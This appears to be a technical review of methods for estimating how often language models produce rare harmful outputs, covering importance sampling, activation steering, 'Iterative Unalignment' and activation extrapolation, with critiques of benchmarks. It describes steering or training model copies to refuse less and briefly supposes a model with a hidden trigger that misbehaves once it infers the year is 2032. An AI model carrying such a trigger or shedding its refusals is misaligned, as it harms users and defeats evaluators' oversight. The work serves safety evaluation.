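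Bai and colleagues also define a weaker standard, under which the missed share need not vanish but must stay below 100%. They test it on a ten-step random walk, where the event is getting far enough from zero in either direction at any point. The two directions are equally likely, but the proposal favors only one. In the rarest case, the true probability was about 1.90 × 10⁻⁷. The one-sided proposal gave 9.43 × 10⁻⁸ with a 95% margin of 7%, while a proposal covering both sides gave 1.93 × 10⁻⁷ with a margin of 12%. The one-sided estimate missed half the event, yet its interval was tighter and lay far below the true probability.

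They consider this result acceptable because the order of magnitude is right. An error of a factor of two is harmless for some decisions. But a proposal that kept missing 90% of events as they became rarer could meet the same standard, even though its estimates would be ten times too low.

### Does the argument carry over to text?

The estimate's precision applies to the whole risk only if the evaluator has good reason to think the proposal misses a small share of it. Sometimes the event's definition gives such a reason. If the event is that a particular word appears in the first ten tokens, the evaluator can list the ten positions and check that the proposal reaches all of them, though many different beginnings can still precede the word at each position. An independent estimate of the event's probability would also help, if one existed.

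For most harmful behaviors, neither is available, and the features that protected the one-route proposals in these simulations may be absent. In Glasserman and Wang's example, the likelier route accounts for a growing share of the event's probability as the event gets rarer, because the two routes' probabilities shrink at different exponential rates. But an evaluator has one language model and one event at a fixed rarity, and several modes may have similar probabilities. There may even be a thousand modes that each account for a tenth of a percent of the event's probability, in which case a proposal could miss most of the risk by missing most of the modes, even though no single omission matters.

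Another difference is that Bai and colleagues use an optimizer that looks for the most probable route first, then the next, while training a language model to fail doesn't find failures in order of probability. In one experiment, they studied how often random noise makes a small neural network misread a handwritten digit. A week of computing found the first 100 routes, but more remained. Stopping early was reasonable because each remaining route was less likely than those already found. When a language model is trained to fail, the first failure to appear is the one that training can reach most easily, and it may be a minor mode under the base distribution.

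Some of their proposals also covered more than they were designed to. In a one-sided version of the random walk, the event has ten routes, one for each step at which the walk can cross the threshold. At the rarest setting, a proposal aimed at the main route gave 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 6%, and one aimed at all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 12%. This agreement doesn't show that minor routes can be ignored, because the first proposal sampled them too. The main route held only 85% of the probability, so an estimator that missed the rest would have been 15% too low. The first proposal reached the other routes because a shifted bell curve still overlaps its neighbors, and about 39 of the 10,000 samples landed in those routes' regions.

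The notion of a neighbor is less dependable for text. A proposal that makes one wording of an answer common will probably make close paraphrases more common too, but whether it also makes the same behavior more common in another language depends on how the model represents both.

### What separate modes look like in language

With a fixed prompt, the modes are different kinds of answer. The model might fail in its first sentence, or begin with a refusal and drift into the failure later. It might answer in another language, in a character's voice, or inside code or a story. An agent can reach the same bad result by using different tools or by taking the same steps in a different order. If prompts vary as well, the modes also include the topic and wording of the request, the persona the user sets up and the preceding context. A mode may also depend on a hidden trigger, such as the inferred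 year in Hilton's example.

There is no single correct way to count modes. For importance sampling, two groups of texts are separate modes if a change to the sampling distribution that makes one common leaves the other rare. The same failure in English and in Finnish might be one mode for one proposal and two for another. The number of texts in a mode is also a poor guide to its importance, since a few short, plain answers may have more total probability under the base model than thousands of elaborate ones.

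The judge can also make the estimate miss a mode. If it cannot evaluate Finnish text, it will mark the Finnish failures as harmless, and the estimate will leave them out even if the proposal is perfect.

### How training loses a mode

Training can easily produce, by accident, a proposal that makes one mode five million times more common and leaves another alone. In each round of training, Yang and colleagues draw a batch of texts from the current proposal, then adjust the proposal to increase a search signal on those texts. A route to the behavior that appears early can gain probability and supply more of the next batch. The update can also lower the probability of routes that have not appeared, making them harder to find later. A penalty for moving away from the base model slows this down. When the penalty was too weak, the proposal collapsed onto the texts that the signal favored most,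 and the estimates were far too low.

The search signal can also leave out a mode from the start. Yang and colleagues use a signal separate from the event's definition because failures are too rare at first to guide the training. They describe how well the signal matches the event using precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts favored by the signal that belong to the event, and recall is the share of the event that the signal favors.

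Low precision is a less serious problem than low recall. Suppose the proposal produces only texts that score highly on the signal, and a tenth of them are real failures. The judge rejects the rest, and getting the error down to 10% takes about 900 samples. The evaluator sees the low hit rate and can draw more samples. But if recall is a tenth, the result can be the two-mode case, in which the estimate is ten times too low and the hit rate looks excellent.

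For this reason, Yang and colleagues suggest aiming the signal at a condition that every instance of the event must meet. Their example is an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal that favors any delete command also favors attempts without the permissions, but it includes every real failure. High recall still doesn't guarantee coverage, because the optimizer may concentrate on one part of what the signal favors.

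They ran a small test of such mismatches with GPT-2 Small. They trained one proposal to produce the word "connect" and used it, without further training, to estimate the probabilities of five events. One was that the word appears. In the OR events, certain other words also counted, so part of each event lay outside the training target. In the AND events, "connect" had to appear with other words, so producing "connect" was necessary but not sufficient. The error was lowest for the single word and grew as they added words with either OR or AND.

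Yang and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it involves one proposal and very simple events. It shows that both kinds of mismatch reduce accuracy, but the mismatch is probably easier to notice with an AND event, because the evaluator sees few hits. With an OR event, the proposal keeps producing "connect", and every one of those texts is a hit.

### Why the training penalty cannot see the missing mode

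The penalty that Yang and colleagues use is a reverse KL divergence. Within the event, it compares the proposal's hits, q_E, with the ideal proposal q*, and averages over the proposal's own samples:

KL(q_E ‖ q*) = average of log(q_E/q*) over hits from q_E.

The chi-square divergence that determines the variance can also be written as the average of (q*/q_E − 1)² over the same hits. Both divergences are zero only when the proposal matches q* exactly, so in principle both favor full coverage, but they behave very differently in a finite batch.

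Yang and colleagues show this with a toy event whose probabilities are all known. Their proposal concentrates on one side of the event and puts too little probability on the other. Most batches contain no samples from the undersampled side, and the chi-square computed from them is far below its true value. The reverse KL estimates cluster around the true value.

In the two-mode failure, q*/q_E is 0.1 for a text in A, so a batch that contains only A texts gives a chi-square of 0.81, when the true value is about 405,000. The same batch gives a reverse KL of log 10 (about 2.3), which is correct to four digits because the neglected mode contributes almost nothing to it. If a proposal misses a share m of the event completely and covers the rest perfectly, the reverse KL is log(1/(1 − m)), which is only 0.7 when half is missing and 2.3 when 90% is missing.

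The evaluator can't compute even the value of 2.3, because q* depends on the unknown μ. If the evaluator substitutes the batch estimate, 10⁻⁷, for μ, then q*/q_E = 1 for every hit and both divergences come out as zero.

In training, Yang and colleagues avoid needing μ by applying the penalty to all samples and comparing the proposal directly with the base model. In their comparison, this reverse KL penalty gave in-event weights that spanned far fewer orders of magnitude than a chi-square penalty did. But they state that it cannot recover modes that the search signal systematically misses. The penalty limits how strongly the proposal concentrates on the routes it has found, but does not direct it toward the others.

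Taking the samples from the base model instead does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tried this for a token that appears in about one in a billion GPT-2 texts, and the penalty did not stop the proposal from concentrating on part of the event. They usually train on 38,400 texts, and a base-model sample of that size has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing the token. Even an exact penalty would hardly help, because it averages over all base-model texts, and only about one in a billion of them contains the token.

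## What goes wrong when the proposal has to cover the space of prompts?

Yang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments fixed the prompt, so only the output was random. When the prompt is random, the proposal has to make dangerous prompts common while giving enough probability to every important kind. Wu and Hilton at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) built a benchmark for this problem that later studies have reused. Its models are small enough that the correct answers can be found by brute force.

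### A benchmark with known answers

The benchmark uses three transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. A transformer gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The event occurs when a chosen target token gets the highest logit and so becomes the model's output.

Wu and Hilton defined eight distributions over prompts of 21 to 34 tokens. One imitates hexadecimal strings, one samples Spanish tokens by frequency, and one fills the gaps in "A for _ R for _ C for _" with random words that start with the right letter. Because the tokens are independent, p(x), the probability of a prompt x, is easy to compute, but most of the prompts are gibberish.

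To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and limited each estimation method to roughly 65,536 model calls per distribution or per token. With that many calls, naive sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a token whose probability is 10⁻⁷. The references are uncertain at the bottom of the range, because a token with a probability just above 10⁻⁹ appeared only about five times in the 4.3 billion runs, which gives its reference a standard error of nearly half its value.

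### Changing the odds of each token

The simpler of Wu and Hilton's two samplers is Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). It keeps the tokens independent and changes the odds at each position. It begins with 256 prompts from the base distribution. For each one, it computes the gradient of the target token's logit, which predicts roughly how much that logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. Averaging over the batch gives each possible token at position i a score sᵢ, and the next proposal is

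qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect the proposal. At T = 1, if one token scores 2 points higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 7.4. ITGIS draws a new batch from this proposal, recomputes the gradients, blends the new scores with the old ones, and continues for 256 batches. Each batch gives an importance sampling estimate, with weights based on the proposal it was drawn from, and the final estimate is their average.

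Every token that is possible under the base distribution is also possible under the proposal, so the estimator is unbiased. But a proposal that samples tokens independently cannot represent a failure that depends on a combination of tokens. In Wu and Hilton's example, the target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same.

An independent proposal can do worse than naive sampling. Suppose each of the last two tokens is one of 1,000 equally likely words, and the event is that they match, so its probability is 0.001. An independent proposal can't make all the matching pairs common at once, only those of particular words. If it raises "blue" to a probability of one half at both positions, a quarter of its samples are hits, but nearly all of them are "blue blue", which accounts for a thousandth of the event's probability. A batch of 1,000 samples has a 78% chance of containing no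 other match, and the estimate is then about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too low.

### Searching with a random walk

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt at once. Its proposal is

q(x) = p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z,

where M_t(x) is the target token's logit on prompt x and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the space of prompts. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient there to suggest a replacement token, and then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each prompt with probability q(x) in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They ran 32 walks side by side, discarding the first 1,024 steps of each and keeping the next 2,048.

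The weight of a prompt is Z exp(−M_t(x)/T), which requires Z. Since 1/Z equals the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) under the proposal, the same walk can supply it. The estimate becomes a ratio:

μ̂ = [sum of exp(−M_t/T) over the hits] / [sum of exp(−M_t/T) over all samples].

If the walk misses important failing prompts, the sum in the numerator is too small and the estimate is too low. The sum in the denominator depends heavily on ordinary prompts with low target logits, which the walk tends to miss, and this makes the estimate too high. Wu and Hilton report that how they estimated Z made little difference and that most of the error came from other steps.

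A walk that changes at most one token per step also produces samples that resemble each other, so 65,536 of them provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent samples. If two kinds of failing prompt differ in many tokens, a walk that starts near one may never reach the other. MHIS can therefore miss some failing prompts, even though it can represent combinations of tokens that ITGIS cannot.

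### Estimating a failure without finding one

Wu and Hilton also tested two methods that need no failing prompt. This approach, which they call activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to the model's activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token.

The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the vector of 512 activations that the model computes just before it scores the possible next tokens. QLD collects these vectors for 65,536 ordinary prompts and rescales them so that the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. It then looks for the shortest vector that would make the model output the target token, and splits each prompt's vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. QLD combines every such part with every remainder, which gives 4.3 billion synthetic vectors,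 and reports the share that would produce the target token. Sorting the values first avoids checking every pair.

Recombining the two parts helps more when they contribute more evenly. Wu and Hilton consider an idealized case with two independent, normally distributed quantities, a and b. If the target appears when a + b is very large, getting a positive estimate takes about μ^(−1/2) samples, where μ is the target's probability. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, that is about 32,000 samples. If b counts twice as much as a, it takes about μ^(−5/9) samples, or 100,000. If only a matters, recombining adds nothing, and the method needs about a billion samples, as naive sampling does.

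The other version, Gaussian Logit Difference, was meant as a simple baseline. It fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses that distribution to estimate the probability that the gap closes.

Wu and Hilton are interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing prompt. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. No known method can find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return an estimate of zero. But the outputs behave as if random, so it is easy to estimate the probability of any particular hash as about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

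The model in Hilton's talk that misbehaves once it infers that the year is 2032 could pose a similar problem. If the model needs a combination of clues that no search assembles, importance sampling finds no failures. Extrapolation works from ordinary prompts, so it could still give a positive estimate, but it would have to assume that the activations on those prompts already vary in the way that leads to the failure. If the model's internal signal for "it is 2032" is the same on all of them, recombining its values doesn't produce any new ones.

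The base distribution also has to include such prompts. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests making it "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could receive in use. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of failure would then have to be very strict, because a model might otherwise meet it by accident on strange inputs.

### How the methods compared

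Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss,

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1,

where μ is the reference probability and μ̂ the estimate. It is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio, so rare and less rare tokens count equally. It punishes underestimates more, giving 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would cost infinitely much, and many estimates were zero. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate μ̂ with aμ̂ᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss for each method and distribution.

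The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The constant is the best single number to report for every token, and it stands in for naive sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

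Both samplers beat both extrapolation methods at every model size. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if its estimates were all 3.8 times too low, or all 11 times too high. Wu and Hilton also measured squared error on a logarithmic scale, which is easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, the typical (root-mean-square) error was a factor of about 5.4 for MHIS, 7.5 for ITGIS, 9.3 for QLD and 14 for the constant.

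ITGIS got worse as the models got deeper. Wu and Hilton think larger models are harder to approximate with a linear function and respond more to combinations of tokens. The decline was clearest on the "A for _" prompts, where the loss of ITGIS rose from 0.80 with one layer to 2.30 with four, while that of MHIS fell from 1.23 to 0.55. Wu and Hilton tuned the temperature T on more common tokens. For ITGIS on hexadecimal strings with the four-layer model, the best value was 5, the highest they tried. At a high temperature the gradients change the odds only weakly, so they were probably a poor guide there. ITGIS scored 2.31 on that distribution, and the constant scored 2.48.

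MHIS did poorly on Spanish tokens, scoring between 2.15 and 2.31 at all three sizes, not much better than the constant, while ITGIS scored between 1.10 and 1.66. Wu and Hilton don't explain this. The averages therefore give little guidance about which sampler to trust on a new distribution.

QLD improved with more samples but leveled off before it caught up with the samplers. Wu and Hilton attribute this to its assumption that the two parts of each activation are independent. The comparison may also understate what sampling can do. ARC notes that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, but that the team left them out because it cared more about extrapolation.

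### What the correction was hiding

Adjusting the estimates before scoring them requires the reference probabilities, which an evaluator would not have. Wu and Hilton scored each token with an adjustment fitted to the other tokens, but those tokens also had reference probabilities. The constant b matters most because it turns every estimate of zero into a plausible small number.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same benchmark with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could score the raw estimates. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS frequently found no triggering prompt and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu explain that removing the correlation between two quantities does not make them independent,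 and that activations take extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts.

The ranking of methods also changed. On the two-layer model, both samplers had beaten QLD after Wu and Hilton's correction. Without the correction, and with a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, QLD was the strongest of the older methods on that model and roughly tied with a new method by Parulekar and Liu. Under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, QLD beat the new method because QLD tended to overestimate. For someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, an overestimate may be tolerable, but a zero from a sampler is more dangerous because it could mean either that the event is negligible or that the search failed.

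The search problem also seems to get harder on larger models. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to speed up MHIS, which normally needs a full run of the model at each step of the walk to decide whether to accept the new token. They added a quick gradient-based test that discards unpromising tokens before that run. On the one-layer model, the test cut running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy, and it also reduced running time with two and four layers. But on GPT-2, the estimates were far from the reference probabilities with or without the test. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because the walk rarely reached the event within 65,536 model calls and the effective sample size was tiny. If they are right, cutting the time per step by 16% would not have helped much.

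### When failures share an obvious feature

Prompt proposals have worked better where the prompts have a simple structure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University looked for rare mistakes on grade-school math problems. They varied the names and numbers in nine problem templates to get about 100,000 questions per template. All questions from a template are equally likely, so the base distribution is again known exactly. To exclude one-off mistakes, they asked each model the same question several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong.

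The failures were concentrated at particular parameter values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the mistakes by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the mistakes by Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water. A proposal with independent parameters can sample such failures more often just by making one value more common.

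The team learned the proposal with the cross-entropy method, which is designed to minimize KL(q* ‖ q), the divergence that determines the required sample size. In each of ten rounds, they drew questions from the current proposal, kept the ones the model got wrong, and reweighted them to the base distribution. They then moved each parameter's probabilities a tenth of the way toward their frequencies among the reweighted failures. Because these steps are small, every parameter value still has more than a third of its original probability after ten rounds, which protects coverage. The team also used a defensive mixture, in which the base distribution had a weight of at least 10%.

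For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the learned proposal matched the precision of naive sampling with 156 times fewer questions, including those used for learning. For every other combination of model and template, the reduction was less than 18-fold, and in a few cases there was none. The gains were largest where failures were rare and concentrated. On the template where Gemini was wrong 2.6% of the time, the mistakes were spread out and the proposal hardly helped.

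Two of the team's choices make the method look more reliable than it would be in practice. They left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure, which are the cases where a rare-event method would be most useful. The cross-entropy method can't start learning until it finds a failure. At a failure rate of one in a million, ten rounds of 100,000 questions, the largest size they used, would have a 37% chance of containing none. They also reported savings only for settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the reference value in at least 98 of 100 repetitions. They could check this because they had stored 16 to 40 answers to every question. An evaluator without such a reference couldn't identify and discard the settings whose intervals were wrong.

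### Real prompts have no known probability

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote down the base distribution themselves. Nobody can do that for the messages that people send to a chatbot. A company with millions of logged prompts has samples from the base distribution, but no formula that gives p(x) for a new prompt, and calculating the importance weight requires p(x).

Red-teaming results usually can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary users. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts and 300 of them make the model fail. The 30% describes only the red team's prompts. To estimate the rate for ordinary users, an evaluator would need to know how likely users are to send each prompt and how likely the red team was to try it. Both probabilities are usually missing. When a person invents attacks, or a program keeps editing a prompt until it works, there is no record of how likely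 each possible prompt was to be produced. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler "as long as the required importance sampling ratios can be computed", but they usually can't be.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model in place of real users and defining the base distribution as its output. The model assigns a probability to any prompt, so the weights can be computed, but their accuracy depends on how closely the model matches real users. If two plausible models of user behavior differ by 10% in the same direction on each token, they differ by a factor of nearly 14,000 on a prompt of 100 tokens. The resulting failure rates may differ by less, because errors on different prompts can cancel, but there may be little cancellation when a rare event depends on a few unusual prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra,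 Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct a prompt distribution from a small language model and caution that their probabilities are not estimates of how often a failure would happen in deployment. Changing the small model changed some of their estimates by a factor of up to 100.

Logged prompts allow a limited form of importance sampling. If an evaluator treats a log of ten million prompts as the entire base distribution, each entry has a probability of one in ten million. The evaluator can then test suspicious-looking entries more often and correct for this exactly by weighting the results. This saves model runs, but it measures the failure rate only on the log. A kind of prompt that makes up one in a billion of all messages will probably be absent from the log, and weighting cannot correct for its absence.

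### Small changes in wording

Even if the base distribution were known, similar prompts could still carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues, who build their proposals by steering a model's internal activations, estimated the probability of a harmful answer before and after rewording the request. The rewordings were ordinary ones, not meant to defeat the model's safety training, yet they could shift the probability by multiple orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues conclude that an estimate for a single wording is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

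When the risk varies this much, a few phrasings can account for most of the average. Suppose that 1% of the ways people phrase a request have a failure probability of 10⁻³ and the other 99% have 10⁻⁷. The average is about 10⁻⁵, and almost all of it comes from the risky 1%. An evaluator who picks one phrasing at random and measures it perfectly has a 99% chance of reporting a number about a hundred times too low. With 25 phrasings, there is still a 78% chance that none is risky. All 25 estimates would then agree, and the evaluator would see no sign of the missing risk. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 9,700 phrasings, even if each estimate were exact.

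Better sampling of the outputs does not reduce that number. A proposal over phrasings could, but it would have to find the risky ones, and a gradual search relies on nearby prompts having similar scores. If changing a few words can change the risk by a factor of a thousand, the search may find no failing prompts near one that almost fails, and it may miss failing prompts whose neighbors look safe.

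Angell and colleagues instead estimate the risk of many separate requests and use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to predict the average and worst-case risk of untested requests. They report accurate predictions. The forecast applies to real users only if the tested requests include risky wordings about as often as users write them, which is hard to establish without knowing the distribution of real prompts.

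## How well do proposals built from an altered model work?

When the prompt is fixed, only the model's output is random, and the natural proposal is a changed copy of the model under test. The copy produces fluent text and assigns a probability to every token. It also mostly behaves like the original, which helps keep the importance weights moderate. Angell and colleagues tried this approach on harmful requests, where nobody knows the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues tried it mostly on simple events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately, such as a particular word appearing.

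### Steering a model and then switching back

Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) shift the model's internal activations so it refuses less often. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the text further from anything the base model would write. Two other settings limit this drift.

Token mixing blends the base model's next-token probabilities into the proposal's at every step, but this only weakly limits the weight of a long text. With switching, the altered model writes the opening tokens and the base model writes the rest. If the switch comes after 20 tokens, only 20 of the factors in a 500-token answer's weight can differ from 1.

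Switching works best when the first few words determine whether the model fails, as when it either refuses or starts to comply. Switching may do badly on answers that begin with a refusal and become harmful later. The altered model seldom writes a refusal, so these answers could be rarer under the proposal than under the base model.

To choose the three settings, Angell and colleagues try to minimize KL(q* ‖ q), the divergence that determines the required sample size. Nobody can sample from q*, but only one part of this divergence depends on the proposal, namely −Σ q*(y) log q(y), and q*(y) equals p(y)Φ(y)/μ. They therefore draw k pilot texts using randomly chosen settings, weight each one back to the base model, and look for the settings that minimize

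−(1/k) Σ wᵢ Φ(yᵢ) log q(yᵢ).

For a single query, the unknown μ only rescales this expression, so it doesn't affect which settings are chosen. The chosen settings are those that make the harmful pilot texts most probable, with each text counted in proportion to its weight.

This objective can use only the harmful texts that the pilot found, so a kind of failure that no candidate setting produces adds nothing to the sum. The researchers also chose one proposal per model, based on a tenth of the queries, and used it for every query, so it probably suits some queries better than others.

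They tested these proposals on the same five models and 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they drew 1,000 texts from the proposal and compared the estimate with the failure rate in 10,000 naive samples. Most estimates were close to this reference. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, for example 500 samples to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. When they varied the strength of the shift, the automatically chosen proposal had the lowest mean squared error for every model.

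A similar test covered two milder failures, flattering the user and inventing facts, with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, which was the rarer failure.

### What 10,000 naive samples can confirm

A reference estimate from 10,000 samples cannot fall between zero and 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁴ it rests on a single harmful answer, and the 95% interval for the true probability runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Another estimate could be off by a factor of ten and still be compatible with the reference. The claimed saving also matches the ratio of the sample sizes, since 10,000 is 10 times 1,000 and 20 times 500. The comparison shows that a smaller weighted sample roughly reproduces a larger naive one, but it gives little evidence of how close either would be to the true probability of a much rarer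 event.

Angell and colleagues left out every request whose reference was zero. Judging by how many requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, this removed about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and 73% for Phi-4, but almost none for Llama-3.2-1B. So the comparison covers the safest models least, where naive sampling is most inadequate.

The exclusion can also make a good estimator look bad. A request with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it does, it stays in the comparison with a reference value of at least 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high, so a correct estimate looks too low. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for or against estimates near 10⁻⁴.

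The researchers also raised all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ before comparing them, so an estimate of 10⁻¹² against a reference of 10⁻⁴ would appear a hundred times too low instead of a hundred million times.

For one request to Phi-4, the reported estimate of the probability of a harmful answer is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², while the estimate for the most harmful of 25 rewordings is 1.5 × 10⁻³. If 10,000 answers sampled naively from the original request had included no harmful ones, we could conclude only that the probability was probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60 million times the reported estimate.

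Given this estimate and at most 1,000 samples, the weights of the harmful texts add up to no more than 5 × 10⁻⁹, so every harmful text in the batch was at least 200 million times more probable under the proposal than under the base model. Phi-4 may really be that unlikely to answer harmfully, or it may be more likely to give harmful answers of a kind that the altered copy did not produce, and the weights would look the same in both cases.

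In a naive check with 200 samples per reworded request, the rate of harmful answers roughly matched the larger importance sampling estimates. But 200 samples are too few to test estimates near 10⁻⁶, let alone 10⁻¹².

### A separate test with a larger reference

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, ran a similar test on Qwen 3 4B with 100,000 naive samples per prompt. They took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and measured how well each method's estimates separated those with at least one compliant answer in the 100,000 samples from those with none. Importance sampling from a copy of the model that rarely refuses did worse than their own method, which matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples.

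Pernice and Aranguri's method builds a series of models between the altered copy and the original. It measures the compliance rates of the models that still comply fairly often, fits a straight line to the logarithms of these rates, and extends the line to the original model. This requires no importance weights, but if the true curve bends near the original model, the estimate is wrong by an unknown amount. They acknowledge that the straight-line pattern is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

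This result doesn't directly test the estimator that Angell and colleagues propose, because the altered copy had neither token mixing nor switching. The score also depends only on how the estimates rank the prompts, so a method whose estimates were a thousand times too low for every prompt could still separate the two groups perfectly.

### Training a copy to produce the event

Yang and colleagues change the model's weights directly. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, starts with an exact copy of the base model. In each of 300 rounds, they draw 128 texts from the current copy and adjust a small set of added weights to increase

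(1/128) Σ [S(yᵢ) − λ R(yᵢ)].

Here S is the search signal, R is a penalty for drifting from the base model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For an event in which the word v must appear somewhere in L tokens, the signal is the log-probability that the copy gives to v, averaged over all positions. Training can therefore make progress before v has ever appeared, because raising v's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ increases the signal even if none of the 128 texts contains v.

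The penalty adds up a reverse KL divergence over the steps of each text:

R(y) = Σ_ℓ Σ_u q(u | y₁…y_{ℓ−1}) log [q(u | y₁…y_{ℓ−1}) / p(u | y₁…y_{ℓ−1})],

where the inner sum covers every token u in the vocabulary. Averaged over texts from the proposal, R equals KL(q ‖ p) exactly, because the logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The inner sum takes account of tokens that could have come next as well as the one that did, so the penalty is less noisy than one based on the sampled tokens alone.

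### Why a fixed penalty fails

When Yang and colleagues held λ constant, the number of samples needed rose sharply at both extremes. A weak penalty caused the collapse described earlier, and a strong one produced too few hits.

A simplified model shows both effects. Suppose the base model produces the target word with a probability of 10⁻⁹ at each of 50 steps, whatever came before. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

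expected occurrences per text = 1/(λ log A),

where A is the factor by which the proposal raises the word's odds at each step. With λ = 10, fewer than 1% of texts contain the word. With λ = 0.05, it appears about 1.2 times per text, close to the good setting of one occurrence per text found earlier for this kind of event. With λ = 0.001, the target makes up 88% of all words. The base model's hits nearly always contain the word once, and this proposal would produce such a text about once in 10⁴³ tries, so the estimate would be practically zero.

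This formula hardly depends on the length of the text, because the signal is an average over positions while the penalty is a sum. This fits the stable results Yang and colleagues found at different lengths. But the best λ depends on how much the proposal has to amplify the word and, in a real model, also on the context.

They therefore adjust λ after every round using the effective sample size as a share of the batch. If the share is below a target, λ increases, and if it is above, λ decreases:

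new λ = λ × exp[0.01 × (target − share)].

The target is 0.005 in the early phase, when the share covers all the weights, and 0.1 after the switch to the in-event weights.

With these settings, the rule can only weaken the penalty in the early phase. The effective sample size is always at least 1, so its share of a 128-text batch is at least 1/128, or about 0.008, which is above the target. The rule cannot strengthen the penalty until hits are common, and by then the proposal may have settled on particular ways of producing the event.

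### Calculating a reference without seeing the event

To test their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed accurate probabilities for words that appear about once in a billion texts. They did not wait for the words to appear. Instead, they generated ordinary texts from the base model and, at each step, recorded the probability that the target word would come next. For each text they added up these probabilities, stopping if the word appeared:

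Φ̂(y) = Σ_ℓ p(v | y₁…y_{ℓ−1}) × [1 if v has not appeared before step ℓ, otherwise 0].

Suppose the target word has probabilities 0.001, 0.003 and 0.002 at three successive steps. If the word never appears, the text contributes 0.006. If it appears at the second step, the sum stops there and the text contributes 0.004.

The average of these contributions is exactly μ. If the word v appears at all, it appears for the first time at exactly one step. The event's indicator Φ(y) is therefore the sum, over all steps, of a term that equals 1 if v appears at that step and has not appeared before, and 0 otherwise. Given the text before step ℓ, the probability that v comes next is p(v | y₁…y_{ℓ−1}). Replacing "v appears at this step" with that probability doesn't change the average of any term, so the sum keeps the same average.

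Each text also gives a reference estimate for every word in the vocabulary. Using 1,024,000 texts of 50 tokens, the researchers estimated the probability of GPT-2's rarest test word as 3.97 × 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of 0.74%. Naive sampling would need about 4.6 trillion texts for the same precision.

The calculation removes the randomness of the target word but still relies on ordinary sampling for the text before it. Suppose word fragment A appears in one text in 100 million and is almost always followed by fragment B, which has a total probability of only 10⁻¹⁰ everywhere else. A sample of a million texts has a 99% chance of never including A. The reference value for B would then be about a hundred times too low, possibly with a small standard error. Yang and colleagues publish standard errors only for the rarest event in each setting, which is not necessarily the least certain one.

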